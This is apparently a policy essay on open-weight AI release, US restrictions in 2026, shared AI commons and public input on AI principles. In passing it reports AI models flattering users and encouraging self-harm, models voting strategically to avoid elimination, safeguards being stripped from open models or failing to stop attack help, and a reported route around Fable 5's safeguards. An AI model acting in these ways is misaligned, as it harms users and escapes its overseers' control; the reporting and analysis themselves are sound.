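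The two sides often used different comparisons. Critics of open release could show that a model gave dangerous advice, and supporters could reply that the same advice was available in a library. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. They concluded that most research on misuse had not measured this.

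The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, took a similar view in July 2024. It advised against restricting open weights for the time being, but wanted the government to collect evidence and be ready to act. A lack of evidence therefore favoured release. Critics objected to this default because a release is permanent. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warned that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe.

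### The case for release

The main argument for publishing weights is that no single party should be able to decide who may use a powerful technology. The fullest recent statement of the case is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 200 organisations have signed. The signatories argue that if only a few closed models have advanced capabilities, each becomes a single point of failure.

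They also argue that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas many people can test an open one and develop protections for it. There is some evidence for this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier.

The signatories compare publishing models with open-source software, but the comparison is weak on how flaws get fixed. OpenSSL users install a patch for a security flaw because it protects them, but criminals who find a published model useful have no reason to replace it with a safer version.

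Another argument for open release is that attackers already use advanced AI, so the people who protect hospitals and power companies need models of similar strength. The filters on closed models can mistake defensive work for an attack. OpenAI warned of this when it launched GPT-5.6, and Anthropic admitted that many users found the safeguards on its Fable 5 model too broad.

Finally, open weights give people some independence from foreign suppliers. No government can order a Kenyan university to delete a model already on its server. But Dawn found that France's Mistral was almost the only Western company championing open models, so independence from Washington often means relying on Chinese companies for the next version.

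### The case against release

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show the problem of recalling a released model. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would still work even if OpenAI stopped distributing it.

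Nobody can monitor those copies either, whereas a company that runs a closed model can notice a user who keeps asking for help with break-ins and close their account. Researchers also struggle to find out what people use open models for. The same privacy is part of what attracts hospitals to these models.

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can also remove its safeguards. NIST, the American standards agency, says this is true of open-weight models in general.

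An open-weight model can harm people who have never used it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Someone whose photograph ends up in such an image had no chance to refuse the technology. Closed models can harm bystanders too, but their victims have a company to complain to or sue.

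### Marginal risk in one example

Kapoor and colleagues ask six questions about a release: what the threat is, how large it already is, what defences exist, how much the model adds to the threat, how easily people can defend against the added threat, and what assumptions the answer depends on.

Suppose criminals using existing tools break into small hospitals' computers 100 times a year, and a developer is considering publishing either a modest model or a much stronger one. The figures in this example are invented.

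| | Modest model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins a year without the release | 100 | 100 |
| Extra break-ins that criminals achieve with the model | 5 | 60 |
| Break-ins that defenders prevent with the model | 10 | 25 |
| Break-ins a year after the release | 95 | 135 |
| Marginal risk | −5 | +35 |

A less capable model mostly explains attacks that are already public. Criminals could learn about these elsewhere, so a hospital with no security expert may gain more from the model than criminals do. A more capable model finds flaws nobody knew about. Defenders can look for the same flaws, but a criminal can attack the day a flaw is found, while the hospital has to wait for a repair, check that it doesn't stop the scanners working, and install it.

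The result therefore depends on how quickly people can fix the flaws the model finds. If software makers had used a closed version of the strong model for a year before the release, they might already have fixed most of them. The extra break-ins might then fall from 60 to 20, and publishing the model would again prevent slightly more break-ins than it caused.

The method can mislead people who compare each model only with the last one. If ten releases each raise the number of break-ins by 5 per cent, each looks minor, but together they raise it by 63 per cent. The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A release may save a company money on software, while a patient whose hospital has to cancel her operation after a break-in gets nothing from it.

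### What the tests and the 2026 survey found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The newer gap is close to the four months Epoch found on general tests.

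The gap between the best closed models and open ones gives defenders time to prepare for what the closed models can already do. AISI warned that defenders now have less time, according to The Decoder, which adds that the open models are also much cheaper to run.

That month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the latest frontier models. One test used 41 real flaws from part of the Chrome browser and recorded how far each model got towards a working attack. The Decoder reported that K3 still did better than GLM-5.2 and that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

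Neither institute sells models, so these are probably the most trustworthy figures available. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs American export controls. The figures also give a gap in months, which does not measure how many more hospitals criminals will break into.

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The problems fall into five groups:

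- keeping dangerous material out of the training data
- making safeguards harder to remove
- testing what a model can do after somebody has tampered with it
- releasing models in stages
- tracing where copies and altered versions go

The first approach, removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model learns less of it, has had some success. One team filtered out material on dangerous biology using less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. This greatly reduced the model's knowledge of the subject, though the filter also discarded many harmless documents. Another team tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

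The survey's 22 authors include people from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and from the Center for AI Safety, which warns of catastrophic risks. They agree that the field is at an early stage and that anyone who tries hard enough can remove a model's safeguards. That supports caution about the most capable models, but it is little reason not to publish a model that couldn't do much harm even without safeguards.

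### The American limits of June 2026

The US government's first restrictions of the summer applied to closed models. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June telling agencies to build a framework for vetting models. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners, including its own foreign staff, off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to take both models offline.

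According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials thought somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had received only spoken evidence of the method, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other companies' models could find the same minor flaws. It also said the order gave no specific details. Outsiders therefore had little to judge by, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

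The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of such export controls. In the 1990s officials had applied export rules to PGP, which people abroad already had. A closed model is much easier to restrict because the company can turn off access.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes how the dispute ended. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then relaxed the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised to give federal testers early access to future models and said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures.

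On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which leaves unclear who chose the customers. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government lifted the limits in early July, after CAISI had tested the model.

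### Kimi K3 and the July letter

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is roughly a hundred times the memory of an ordinary laptop, so most people could use K3 only on somebody else's computers.

K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and officials in Washington reacted quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department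 had considered requiring American companies in 2025 to get a licence to use several Chinese laboratories' models.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) described the two companies as allies in the dispute and noted that developers of closed models gain when governments scrutinise open ones. David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, and others warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

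The industry letter appeared two days later, and K3 triggered it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since altered copies are hard to trace and nobody can reverse a release. But they asked the government not to restrict open models prematurely, to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, and to treat distillation as a normal technique unless someone does it unlawfully. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

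Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. In his statement, published by Anthropic, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop terrorists or hostile governments.

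He wanted the United States to take three other measures: keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

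Nearly everyone in this dispute had money at stake.

| Party | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the letter | Sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it benefits from having many customers |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed | Rent out computers on which others run open models, but also own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively |
| Google and OpenAI | Signed late | Depend on selling closed models, though both also publish less capable open ones |
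| DoorDash, a delivery company | Signed | Uses Kimi for some internal tasks, and open models cost less |
| Anthropic | Declined to sign | Sells closed models and was preparing to offer shares to the public |
| Moonshot | Published K3 | Can win users abroad by giving away the weights |

Amodei's three measures would also help his company. Limits on chips and distillation would slow some of its cheapest competitors. A large company can also afford safety tests more easily than a small one, though he supported exempting less capable models. This is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them wrong. He is right that tests can settle part of the argument about attack and defence, while the signatories mostly assumed the answer. His proposal is weakest on enforcement because the testing would have to include China, as he admits.

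### American decisions since July

By November the government had still not punished any Chinese AI company, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a report from Reuters. Officials were considering a milder step, which was to make American companies state on their websites which Chinese models they used. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. The requirement was meant to discourage companies from using these models, but customers would also have learned which models they were dealing with and gained a little more power to inspect and refuse them.

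Later that month, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, which would go further than the existing exclusion of DeepSeek from civilian agencies. They also found that no American open model matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance. A ban would therefore leave organisations to choose between a weaker open model and a more expensive one.

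The largest effect may come from a measure that doesn't mention open weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right points in the supply chain. Computing power is an obvious candidate. On 19 November a Commerce Department rule took effect for certain data centres outside China that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. Under guidance of 1 December, some operators already doing this must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

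VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters that the restrictions could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 from November to early 2027 or later. It also cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said that losing all its overseas computing power could increase the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Both forecasts come from anonymous sources, and VOA is a US government broadcaster. Chinese developers may also be able to replace some of the lost capacity with Huawei's chips.

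People who have downloaded K3 will keep it, but they may wait longer for its successor. In June the US government cut foreigners off from the best American closed models, and by December it was also making the alternatives harder for Chinese companies to train. The slower pace has a safety benefit, since a wider gap gives defenders more time. But a small business in Brazil has fewer suppliers to choose from, and neither its owners nor the politicians they elect had any say in these decisions.

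### Tiered release and who sets the tiers

Most serious proposals now fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Under tiered release, a developer widens access as evidence of safety accumulates. A new model might first go to testers, then to selected organisations such as software makers, who can use it to find and fix flaws in their products. The public could then use it on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor misuse and withdraw the model. The developer would publish the weights only if tests showed that people could manage the remaining risks. A weak model could skip most of these steps.

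This fits Collingridge's advice to prefer choices that are easy to undo, since every tier except the last is reversible. But during a long wait, schools and hospitals may build their systems around one company's closed model and find it hard to leave. A tier that gives the weights to approved researchers also risks a leak, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA.

The tiers would also need to bind more than one company. Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank and support tiered release, point out that one developer can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They found no common standard for such decisions, and noted that Meta had released Llama 4 without publicly assessing it against the company's own safety framework.

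In their outline, developers and open-source communities build the models, safety institutes and other experts set the thresholds, and governments enforce them. They want the public to understand AI better, but the outline gives people outside those groups no part in deciding how much risk is acceptable. The public has even less of a role in the American system. The June executive order required the administration to set up a process by August for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and that process is classified.

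Secrecy may be reasonable for the details of an attack, but it makes the decisions hard to challenge, as were the encryption licensing decisions that the judges criticised in the Bernstein case. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway. Those protections would help a developer who wanted to publish a model, but not someone who feared being harmed by it.

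Lay people could help decide how much risk to accept when a model is released. Only experts can measure whether a model can break into a hospital's network, but they have no special authority to say how many extra break-ins are worth accepting in return for cheaper software or independence from a foreign company. The Cambridge board of 1976 answered a question of this kind about laboratory research, but took about five months. By AISI's figures, an open model could catch up with a closed one in that time, so a citizens' panel would probably have to set general limits in advance instead of judging each model as it came out.

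## Shared data, models and computing power for AI, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, several groups have tried to build AI together and hold it in common, so that no single company decides whether to share it. They have found data and skilled people fairly easily, but nearly all have had to ask a government or a company for computing power.

### EleutherAI and the Pile

In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that outsiders could use only through the company's servers. The following month a few programmers met on the chat service Discord and formed a group, EleutherAI, to build an open equivalent. Anyone could join the discussion, and the people who did the work mostly decided how to do it.

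Gathering text was the kind of work Benkler thought suited volunteers, because different people could collect different parts. By the end of 2020 EleutherAI had published the Pile, more than 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. Training was harder to divide among volunteers. Google lent the chips for the group's six-billion-weight model in 2021, and the cloud company CoreWeave lent those for a 20-billion-weight model in 2022. EleutherAI never trained a model as large as GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

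The Pile also contained nearly 200,000 pirated books. The site that hosted them removed them in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group complained, but Meta had already used the same collection to train its first LLaMA. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners published the Common Pile, a dataset containing only text that is openly licensed or out of copyright.

### BLOOM

BigScience was the largest attempt to govern a model's development collectively. Hugging Face started it in 2021 as a year-long project. More than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries took part, mostly as volunteers or during work time their employers gave them. French research agencies provided computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Between March and July 2022, the project used 384 of the supercomputer's chips to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that covers 46 human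 languages and 13 programming languages.

About thirty working groups handled questions such as data, model design and the licence, and they usually tried to reach consensus. The organisers began with some of the most widely spoken languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing. Speakers of a language therefore gained a say by taking on some of the work, much as farmers in Valencia do.

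Other decisions were less open. The grant of computing time limited the model's size and training time. Hugging Face's employees did much of the engineering, which probably gave the company more influence than the number of volunteers suggests. BigScience ended on schedule, and nobody trained a successor to BLOOM, although some members later built models for writing code. People can still download BLOOM, but like Llama, it is now outdated.

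### Apertus

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, built Apertus on the national supercomputing centre's Alps computer. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, roughly 40 per cent of it not in English. The universities have permanent staff and public budgets, so they can plan later versions, which BigScience could not do.

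Researchers at these institutions make the decisions about Apertus. They wrote a charter of values they considered Swiss, such as neutrality and consensus, to guide the model's answers to contested questions. They asked a small sample of residents whether they agreed with it, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Website owners had a firmer say over the use of their pages. If an owner had told AI companies' crawlers to keep out, the developers also removed older copies of the site's pages that others had collected before the owner objected. Swiss residents can inspect, run and change Apertus, but they can influence its future only through the politicians who fund the universities.

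### Public computing programmes

Governments have also tried to give researchers computing power without choosing a single AI model for them to build. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers and teachers time on government supercomputers and on cloud services donated by companies. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a full version. Companies supplied much of what the pilot offered. Nvidia valued its contribution at $30 million, and Microsoft valued its own at $20 million.

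The European Union and participating countries set up the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) in 2018 to buy and share supercomputers. Researchers and companies apply for time on them, and reviewers assess the applications. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, matching that would occupy all of JUPITER for about 600 days.

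Ostrom's principles help show what kind of institution each of these is. The scores below are judgements and apply to BigScience while it was making BLOOM, except where they refer to later use.

| Principle | BLOOM | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Partly: the project knew its members, but anyone may download the model | Yes: only eligible applicants get time, in fixed amounts |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | Yes: speakers chose sources for their own languages | Partly: science and industry apply by different routes |
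| 3. Collective choice | Yes, within the limits of the grant | No: representatives of the EU and member countries vote, and users advise |
| 4. Monitoring | Partly: the public could follow the training, but nobody tracks later use | Partly: the centres record each project's use, but they answer to the owners |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | No: the licence offers little between a complaint and a lawsuit | Partly: a centre can cut or suspend a project's time |
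| 6. Conflict resolution | Partly: working groups settled their own disputes, but users have no such forum | Partly: applicants can contest a refusal, but the programme decides |
| 7. Right to organise | Yes: France paid without dictating the rules | No: users have made no rules for officials to recognise |
| 8. Nested layers | Yes: working groups within one project | Yes: European, national and local bodies, all of them official |

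Garrido-Merchán counts both NAIRR and EuroHPC as ways of holding computing power in common. But he also writes that collective choice most sharply separates a commons from a firm or a regulator, and EuroHPC lacks it. Farmers in Valencia help to elect the official who runs their canal, but researchers who apply for time on EuroHPC's JUPITER supercomputer don't elect the people who run it. EuroHPC is better described as state provision, like a public library.

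States can provide machines such as JUPITER, which no users' association could have bought. Elected governments also answer, however indirectly, to people who will never use a supercomputer, while a committee elected by researchers might share the machine out only among researchers. But a government can withdraw what it provides, as happened to the Danish Board of Technology. BigScience combined state provision with self-government, since France supplied the machine and the participants mostly ran the project, but this arrangement lasted for only one grant.

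### Data trusts and cooperatives

One person's data is worth very little to an AI company, so individuals have no bargaining power over how it is used. Data trusts and cooperatives try to solve this by pooling many people's data. In a trust, people hand certain rights over their data to a trustee, who has a legal duty to act in their interest. In a cooperative, the members own the organisation and vote on how it uses the data. The Swiss cooperative MIDATA, founded in 2015, lets members decide which medical studies may use their health records.

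The clearest success in AI is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in a small New Zealand town. Kostakis and Tympas (2025), in *AI as commons*, describe how it asked its community for recordings of te reo, the Māori language. About 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech in ten days, or about seven minutes each. Te Hiku bought its own graphics processors at half price and trained a model with open-source tools. It also wrote a licence meant to stop anyone from using the recordings against the community. Te Hiku isn't formally a trust or a cooperative, but it kept control of the data and the processors.

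Pooling works best for data that companies can't easily get elsewhere, such as medical records or recordings of an endangered language. It gives people much less control over ordinary web pages, which companies have already copied. The name "data trust" can also mislead. In 2018 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a "civic data trust" for a district it planned to build in Toronto. Critics objected that the company was designing the body that would control the company's own data collection. Sidewalk Labs dropped the idea before abandoning the whole project in 2020.

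### Could volunteers train a frontier model at home?

Millions of people own graphics cards that sit idle for most of the day. In 2020 volunteers lent theirs to Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, and together the cards performed more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. Suppose volunteers tried to match Grok 4's training with typical home cards, each sustaining 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, less than half the rate of a top gaming card:

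- One card would need 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 × 10¹³ = 1.25 × 10¹³ seconds, or about 400,000 years.
- A million cards would need about 145 days, if they lost no time to communication or breakdowns.

A million cards is a large but plausible number. Communication between them is the bigger obstacle. Folding@home can give each volunteer a separate piece of work and wait for the answer, but in ordinary training all the machines have to combine their results after every step before any of them can start the next.

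A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending one full update over a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 44 hours. A volunteer could send 78 updates in 145 days, but training a large model usually takes many thousands of steps. The model also would not fit on a home graphics card. Holding one copy would take 125 cards with 16 gigabytes of memory each.

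### How to send less

Researchers have found several ways to reduce this traffic. One is to let each participant train a separate copy of the model for a while before exchanging changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which participants took 30 training steps between exchanges and then sent only their largest changes.

Their software divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and picked the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block took 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each would have taken 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. The software saved the changes it had left out and added most of their value to the next round, so it eventually sent small changes that kept recurring.

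At this rate, the 44-hour upload for a trillion-weight model would take about 36 minutes and happen once every 30 steps. Each participant would also have to download everyone else's changes. In the actual run, participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results.

This method still requires each participant to hold the whole model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split the model into seven stages. Each home graphics card handles one stage and passes its results, compressed about a hundredfold, to a card that handles the next. Cards working on the same stage periodically average a small fraction of their weights in the background, so none has to wait. If a card drops out, the software sends its work to another.

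The company Pluralis tested its Agora system by training a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days. Members of the public supplied 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Over home internet connections, the system processed text at 63 per cent of the rate of data-centre chips with the same nominal computing power.

### The largest runs and who controlled them

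Volunteer projects to train AI models have grown quickly. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early run, published in 2021, in which volunteers with consumer hardware finished in 22 days what would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. A common rule of thumb, that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, allows a rough comparison of later projects.

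| Model | Computing power came from | Approximate training operations | Grok 4's estimated total is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Mostly home graphics cards | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times |
| BLOOM (2022) | A French public supercomputer | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1,300 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Data-centre servers linked over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 times |
| Apertus, larger version (2025) | A Swiss public supercomputer | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 80 times |

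Lidin and colleagues say theirs was the largest collaborative training run over the internet. 0G Labs (2026) disputes this in a press release, claiming to have trained a 107-billion-weight model in July 2025. When it issued the press release, the company was only starting a public retraining whose results it promised to publish, so outsiders had little way to check the original claim. The size of a run also depends as much on the amount of training text as on the number of weights.

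Covenant-72B scored about as well on several standard tests as the largest version of Llama 2, an open model then nearly three years old. It scored slightly better on a test that covers many academic subjects (67.1 per cent against 65.6) and worse on other tests. The two models were trained on different data.

Anyone could join Covenant, but participants were expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars. At least 70 took part over the run, and about 17 contributed to an average round. They earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. To catch cheats, a validator checked whether each participant's update improved the model more on the text assigned to them than on other text. If it didn't, the participant received a negative score, because they might have copied somebody else's work. These checks and penalties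 resemble Ostrom's monitoring and sanctions, but Covenant's developers had already chosen the data and the design.

Pluralis let people join with far cheaper equipment, but it used its own software to decide who could enter and which stage they worked on. Its ownership plan, described by Avraham and colleagues, aims to prevent anyone from extracting the complete weights, so that the people who trained a model can share the money it earns. That money might pay for later training, whereas free software projects have often struggled to fund further development. But contributors would have less freedom than with an open-weight model, because those who disagreed with the group could not take a copy and leave.

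Epoch AI finds that decentralised training is technically feasible at frontier scale and has been growing about 20-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in a little over two years, enough for Covenant's successors to match Grok 4. But the leading companies are growing too, and each jump requires many more people to lend expensive machines. Epoch AI thinks decentralised developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade.

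A donor can provide more computing power much faster. In September 2026 a project called Marin used computing power donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife to begin training a model with 535 billion weights, of which it uses 23 billion at a time. By the same rule of thumb, training it takes about five times as many operations as training Covenant-72B. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the project publishes its code, experiments and training records as it goes, and that it publicly predicted the model's score. The first stage of training was due to finish on 1 December. Outsiders could inspect this training far more closely than any company's, but it depended on the foundation's gift.

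### Nvidia buys the host

Most open models also depend on a single website, Hugging Face, which has over 18 million users and hosts more than 3 million models, including BLOOM and Apertus. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on the company's blog that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. He promised that the site would remain open to every model builder, support other companies' chips and clouds, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware.

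Hugging Face had been wary of this kind of dependence. It turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025, reportedly because it did not want one dominant investor (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had warned in 2024 that concentrated power was the biggest risk in AI. The Bloomberg column *The $13 billion Hugging Face deal would crown Nvidia king of AI*, published in Business Standard, suggests that the higher price and interest from other buyers may have changed the company's mind.

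Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep open models available. OpenAI and Google are developing their own chips, while people who run open models still need to buy or rent them. Alliancy's *L’open source peut-il rester souverain sous la coupe de Nvidia ?* reports that Nvidia told the American financial regulator that open models could support demand for its products, and that other companies were lobbying for laws to restrict these models. Nvidia therefore seems unlikely to close the site.

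Nvidia's influence over how people use the site is a more realistic worry. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that Nvidia would learn which models and datasets were becoming popular. Nvidia could also arrange for models on the site to run fastest on its own chips, as commentators noted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Doing so would not break any of Huang's promises. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, a post on an Italian software company's blog, observes that Hugging Face's download software uses the company's own site by default, which adds to users' dependence on it. Users can choose another address, but most have no reason to.

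The people who upload models have no vote on the sale and no contract that holds Nvidia to its promises. They can move their files elsewhere, but they can't take the site's address or its 18 million users with them. Competition authorities have more power. Two unnamed people told Reuters in late October that the US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI (*Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, NDTV). Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, which left officials time to turn its promises into binding conditions, as the attorneys general did with OpenAI. Nvidia had already given up one purchase under pressure from regulators, its bid for the chip designer Arm, in 2022.

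### Does an AI commons only supply companies?

Some critics think that shared AI resources mostly become free supplies for the companies that own the chips. Kostakis and Tympas, who favour an AI commons, take this danger seriously. Volunteers built Linux partly in the hope of making technology more equal, but it became the foundation of the largest technology companies. Similarly, EleutherAI's volunteers could not afford to train a model as large as GPT-3, but Meta used the books they had collected in the Pile.

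Kostakis and Tympas reply that communities don't need enormous models. They give the example of the YouTuber PewDiePie, who ran a "council" of AI models on his own equipment and replaced them with simpler ones when they began voting strategically to avoid elimination. This shows that a person can control models at home, but other people had trained them. Te Hiku is better evidence because it trained its own. Its success supports using small models for a particular job, such as recognising speech in one language, but doesn't show that a community could build a general assistant as good as the leading ones.

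They also want public money to go directly to community projects and shared computing cooperatives, and governments to favour suppliers that communities actually govern. These measures address the objection better because they would give a commons some computing power of its own. They would also make the commons depend on the state, and the Swiss and French examples suggest that universities and research agencies are more likely than neighbourhood groups to win the money.

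Copying a dataset doesn't use it up, so the objection is partly mistaken about what counts as a loss. A company does damage if it adds to the cost of upkeep without helping to pay for it, as companies do when their AI crawlers put load on Wikipedia's servers, or if it uses the data in ways the contributors would have refused. A commons can keep its knowledge free and still charge for delivering it. Since 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation has sold large companies a faster and more reliable feed of its articles, while everyone else can still read and copy them for free.

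Payments like these can maintain an encyclopaedia, but they fall far short of the cost of training a frontier model. A group that wants a say over the next model needs a reliable source of computing power. Governments that lend their supercomputers could help by asking for benefits such as published weights and data in return, and by letting users vote on how to allocate computing time. France came close to this arrangement with BLOOM, at a cost of about €3 million.

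## Citizens' assemblies and public input on AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, companies and governments have asked members of the public what AI models should and shouldn't do. Companies have mostly collected opinions on how their own chatbots should behave, then decided for themselves what to do with the answers. Governments, universities and campaigners have preferred citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot to resemble the population learn about a subject, discuss it and make recommendations. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for using these assemblies on AI.

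### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to see what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

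Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected the statement that AI should report illegal activity, for example, because a constitution alone can't enable a chatbot to do that. This was sensible for the experiment, but it removed an opinion about AI because that opinion didn't suit one training method.

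To choose among the 275 statements, the software sorted participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. It then scored each statement by estimating the probability that a random member of each group would agree with it and multiplying the two probabilities. Suppose 95 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement. The larger group had nearly two-thirds of the participants, so about 72 per cent of everyone agrees, and the statement would easily win a referendum. But its score is only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, well below the cut-off of 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85 per cent of each group agrees. The researchers chose that cut-off because it produced 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

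The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models in the same way, except that one used the public's principles and the other used Anthropic's. During training, a model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, an AI system picks the answer that better fits a principle, and further training favours answers like the ones picked.

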